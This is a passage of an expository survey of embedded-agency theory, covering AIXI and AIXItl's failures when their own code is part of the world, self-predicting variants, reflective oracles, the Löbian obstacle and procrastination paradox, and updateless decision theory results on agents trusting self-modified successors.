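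An example with invented numbers shows how a small tolerance for error can lead to a large loss. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the reward at the step before, so the whole future is worth at most 10. The agent accepts any option whose value is within 0.01 of the best. The rewards from 66 steps ahead onwards are together worth at most $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, about 0.0096, so the agent may install a program that will earn nothing from that point on. An agent that could not rewrite itself would choose again at every step, and its value would never fall more than 0.1 short of the best.

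Discounting makes distant losses look negligible now, so an agent that can rewrite itself can commit to them before they are close enough to matter. This seriously limits the 2016 theorem. The repair to AIXI's planning rule is correct, but its guarantee requires exact maximisation, which no real machine can achieve and which makes AIXI itself impossible to build.

### A game that AIXItl cannot win

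The second objection is that AIXI's hypotheses leave out its own program. In 2014 Soares, a researcher at MIRI, used a game to show the consequences for AIXItl, which Hutter had called superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length. In the game's simulated world, AIXItl is a program in one robot's memory, which another robot can read.

The first robot carries cargo worth \$1 and the second carries cargo worth \$100. The second will drop its cargo if the first has visibly committed itself to dropping its own. It cannot simulate an enormous program, so it checks the first eight registers of the first robot's memory for a short routine that will drop the cargo at the next step and do nothing else in the meantime.

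A small fixed program can arrange its registers in this way and collect the \$100. AIXItl cannot, however large it is and however often the game repeats, because it controls only its output register, and the registers it would need to rearrange hold its own code. So AIXItl is not the best program of its size among those that must run inside the world.

Hutter's theorem still holds, because it compares agents only by their outputs. But the defence that worked against Yudkowsky's game with copies is weaker here, because that game gave each contestant a different opponent, while Soares's second robot applies the same test to every agent.

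Soares answered that if AIXItl's output were connected to its own program memory, which is the obvious repair, the machine would be AIXItl only for the first step, and Hutter's proofs would not apply to whatever it became. One reader suggested letting AIXItl write a temporary program, run it, and then reload AIXItl from a backup that the temporary program cannot touch. Such a machine could pass the inspection if the backup lay outside the eight registers, though a stricter robot could insist that there be no backup. The failure therefore depends partly on how an engineer connects AIXItl to its hardware, which Hutter's definition leaves open.

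In Soares's second example, thinking hard produces heat. A box lets an agent take one prize, or all ten if it first solves a computationally demanding problem, but destroys the prizes if it detects that the agent is overheating. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs at every step and cannot decide to think less. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example. An approximation of AIXI that controlled which calculations its hardware performed would learn that some produce heat. The test is unfair to an approximation without that control, which could still learn to predict that it will heat up.

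### What AIXI could learn about its own machine

Some of Soares's readers thought Solomonoff induction was more capable than the objection implied. Its mixture contains programs that simulate a robot in a room, with a camera, a motor and a processor that behaves much like AIXI. If AIXI is running in such a robot, these programs will predict its observations well and gain weight. People can learn that they have a brain, so it would be odd if a perfect learner could not.

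The reader who pressed this argument furthest eventually found a gap in it. Each program in the mixture can simulate light reaching the camera and a signal reaching the processor, but it takes AIXI's next action as an input from outside the simulation. A program could simulate a laser cutting the processor in half, and AIXI's calculation would still supply it with actions. The reply about unresponsive environments still applies, and still depends on those environments' weights. Soares thought the open question was whether Solomonoff's weights were the right ones to start from. He did not claim that induction could not learn these facts.

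Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on a related criticism, that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head because none of its hypotheses describes its death. One replied that AIXI considers environments in which the screen goes black and the reward stays at its minimum forever, and that these serve the same purpose as a hypothesis about death. On this view, AIXI might not know about anvils in advance, but the same is true of any learner. Tampering with AIXI's actions raises no new problem either. If choosing one action has the effect of another from cycle 718 onwards, that is a different environment, and the mixture includes it as long as the change is computable.

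Wyeth gives a case this reply does not cover. A robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own decisions rather than predicting them.

The two sides describe faults in different places. If radiation damages the cable to the robot's arm, AIXI chooses "left", sees the arm go right, and learns from it. If radiation damages the processor, the machine outputs "right", and its history records "right" as the action taken. AIXI's hypotheses all correctly predict what follows from "right", so it has nothing to correct and expects to choose "left" next time. Wyeth and Hutter have proposed a "hardened" AIXI that works out at every step what it should have chosen in the past and attributes any discrepancy to the environment. This lets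 AIXI learn about processor faults too, provided the processor works correctly during the check.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A more direct repair lets the hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the simplest version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent's own actions become evidence about the world it is in.

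This could help in games against a copy. If an agent has learned that its opponent usually makes the same move, its own cooperation is a sign that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose the agent expects the copy to cooperate with probability 0.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.1 if the agent defects. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting has one of 1.4.

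AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in the mixture, so there may be no hypothesis that ever predicts them well, and this can make the predictions of percepts fail too. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some action sequences, joint AIXI's mixture never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the correct percepts as a whole falls to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture cannot fail this way, because it includes the copying program with a fixed positive weight and is not used to predict the actions.

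However, they also proved that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 at each step. Without rescaling, the probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs in the mixture stop producing output. Nobody has established whether this result extends to random environments. Both results concern the worst possible actions, and joint AIXI might never choose the sequences that make its predictions fail. The paper therefore confirms that the objection describes a real mathematical difficulty, but does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly.

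Researchers at MIRI found a way to avoid the difficulty in 2015. They gave both the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A question has the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

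That freedom to answer at random removes the contradiction that arose with Orseau and Ring's executor. For example, a program could query the device about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the device would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below, the device would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is one half, with the device answering yes or no with equal probability.

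An AIXI built on such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain another copy of it. This answers the second objection for an agent with unlimited computing power. No computer can implement such an oracle exactly, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that a program can approximate one with answers that improve over time and eventually settle. No one has shown that AIXI itself can be approximated this well. Wyeth and Hutter describe reflective AIXI as an excellent approach with a serious limitation, which is that it still ignores computing time. It is therefore unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

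In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed Self-AIXI, which keeps one mixture over environments and a separate one over policies. It learns about its own policy by watching what it does. Write $w(\nu \mid h)$ for the weight of environment $\nu$ after history $h$, $\omega(\pi \mid h)$ for the weight of policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in $\nu$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Self-AIXI then chooses

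$$\arg\max_a \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h) \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$$

Self-AIXI maximizes only over its present action. It predicts what it will do later, whereas AIXI assumes that it will choose well. Catt and colleagues wanted to replace computationally demanding planning with learning and did not discuss self-modification, but the change affects the two-step example. Suppose Self-AIXI predicts that it will output 1 with probability 0.9 if it leaves its program alone and 0.1 if it rewrites it. Leaving the program alone is then worth 0.9 and rewriting it is worth 0.3, so Self-AIXI declines the rewrite. It still needs some basis for those predictions before it makes an irreversible choice.

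Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, in expectation, under two main conditions. The agent's own policy must be among those it considers, and the agent must be "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on how it values actions it does not take. They conjecture that the second condition nearly always holds. An approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three of five test environments and matched it in the other two.

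Wyeth objects that they give no example of an agent that meets the first condition, though reflective oracles supply one. He also objects that the second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. He illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach another island. It can swim well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose crossing is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in, because its equation assumes it will make the best choice afterwards. A self-predicting agent that gives itself only an even chance of swimming values jumping in at 0.5, so it stays on the shore, where it learns nothing about what it would do in the water.

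The assumption that makes AIXI accept a bad rewrite also spares it needless self-doubt. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can allow for damage to its program, but it may fail to carry out good plans. In a July 2025 essay, Wyeth combined a reflective oracle with joint prediction of actions and percepts, and offered a theorem that such an agent does nearly as well as the best possible one if it trusts itself enough. According to a later note on the essay, the proof is broken because the agent may underestimate actions it does not take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

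### Trusting a successor's proofs

An agent that needs a guarantee before it installs a new program can't get one by predicting its own behaviour from experience. To address this, Fallenstein and Soares translated Orseau and Ring's embedded setting into formal logic in 2014. Their agent has a fallback policy that prescribes a safe default, such as doing nothing. A "suggester", which may be very clever but isn't fully trusted, proposes a different action together with a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent takes the proposed action if a simple checker verifies the proof.

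Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this agent never does worse, in expectation, than its fallback. The question is whether the agent can use the same argument to approve a successor built in the same way. Let $T$ be the agent's own formal theory and $T'$ the successor's. The agent can show that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own. It can also see from the successor's code that the successor will depart from this fallback only with a proof in $T'$. To conclude that departing does no harm, it needs the principle

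$$T \vdash \forall n:\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(n) \to \varphi(n)$$

which means that whatever $T'$ proves about the numbers coding actions and observations is true. If both theories are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, Löb's theorem rules this out, and the agent meets the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong if an agent trusts its own theory anyway, a problem they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent's only goal is for somebody to press a button at some time. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice again with the same program. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is just as good. Because it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

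An agent that uses ordinary ZFC presses the button because it cannot prove that its later self is trustworthy. This obstacle thus keeps the agent from accepting an argument that only looks sound, and any method of removing it, even one that doesn't rely on proofs, has to avoid letting the paradox back in. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities to escape the obstacle turned out to allow almost the same endless postponement.

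Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. The first is a series of ever weaker theories, like the steps down from PA+2 to PA+1 to PA, in which an agent that starts seven levels above ZFC can justify seven rewrites and then has to stop. The second uses an infinite series of true theories in which each justifies trust in the next, so it permits unlimited rewrites. However, this trust extends only to statements of the form "at every time $t$, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. That includes "The AI has not destroyed the world by time $t$" but excludes "Somebody will press the button eventually", which blocks the argument for postponement.

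They adapt the second method to an agent that maximises a discounted sum of utility. Utility at each step is at most 1, so the agent can bound the discounted utility after a given time by the total weight of the remaining steps. Comparing an action with the fallback then becomes a series of finite checks, which is the permitted form. This requires computable weights and expected utilities, so the method does not work for AIXI's mixture.

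This analysis also applies to the Gödel machine, which has a very similar design but compares a rewrite with continuing its own search for proofs. Its fallback therefore depends on proofs it has not yet found. Fallenstein and Soares expect this to make it very difficult for the machine ever to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem would still be true, but it would describe rewrites that the machine seldom or never makes.

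### Trust without proofs

Löb's theorem concerns provability, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This suggested that agents which maximise expected utility might trust their successors more easily, but he did not prove that any such agent would. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several results of this kind. In that paper, one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. An agent's properties tile if its earlier versions trust its later ones.

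Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, seven years after he had questioned where AIXI's reward comes from. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for \$10, and on tails it pays the agent \$100 if the agent would have handed over the \$10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth \$45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses \$10. An ordinary agent refuses at that point, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. A UDT agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

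UDT has two versions. With $\pi^*$ for the agent's policy, $o$ for an observation and $E$ for the expectation under its original beliefs, they are

$$\text{UDT 1.1:}\quad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E(u \mid \pi^* = \pi)$$

$$\text{UDT 1.0:}\quad \pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} E(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a)$$

UDT 1.1 chooses a response to every possible observation at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on what the agent does and not on how its program works. This assumption excludes the Simpleton Gambit and the robot that inspects memory registers, where an agent gains by having a certain program.

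They find the result unsatisfying for another reason. The agent makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation, so it has no later self to trust. They want an agent that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. Orseau and Ring's equation (4) violates this principle too, since an oracle works out everything the successor will do.

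UDT 1.0 decides on each response separately and is uncertain about the others, which is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It earns \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If at the second press it thinks it pressed red the first time with probability $r$, red is worth $5r$ and green is worth $10(1-r)$, so it presses red whenever $r$ is above two thirds. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself into UDT 1.1.

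A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that these failures do not arise. Demski and colleagues first assume it outright, and object to their own result that the agent then trusts itself only because they have supposed its decisions to be good. Their main theorem breaks the assumption into smaller ones. Consider a rewrite that forces the agent to respond to some other observation in a particular way. The proof has four steps:

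1. The rewrite is worth exactly as much as a harmless imitation of it, given that the agent will make the forced response anyway. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present action that changes nothing in the program and a response to the other observation.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best such present action, given that the other response will be whatever the agent's own maximisation selects. This requires the agent to have faith in its maximisation, and to expect no conflict between the two choices.
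4. The agent already knows that it selects its responses by maximising, so this last condition adds nothing. The rewrite is worth no more than the best action that leaves the program alone.

In this proof the agent knows how it will choose but not what it will choose, which is the kind of self-trust that proof-based agents could not achieve. However, the proof severely restricts rewrites. Each one can change only one response, cannot trigger further rewrites, and always works as intended. The result also rules out only a strict preference for rewriting, so an agent could still make a rewrite it considers just as good as not rewriting.

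Demski and colleagues regard the faith required in the third step as one of the main weaknesses. The agent must value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. AIXI's equation builds in a similar assumption, because its inner maximum gives each later decision its full value in advance. The equation cannot represent doubt about this assumption, while a UDT agent needs beliefs about its own reasoning that happen to support it.

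A computer with limited time would have to form those beliefs before it had finished the relevant calculations. The best-developed theory of such beliefs is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an agent using UDT relies on them to work out what it would have committed itself to. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier worked out a version of UDT for this setting, but it was not very good and led to no tiling theorem. The 2025 paper ends with conjectures about which further conditions might be enough.
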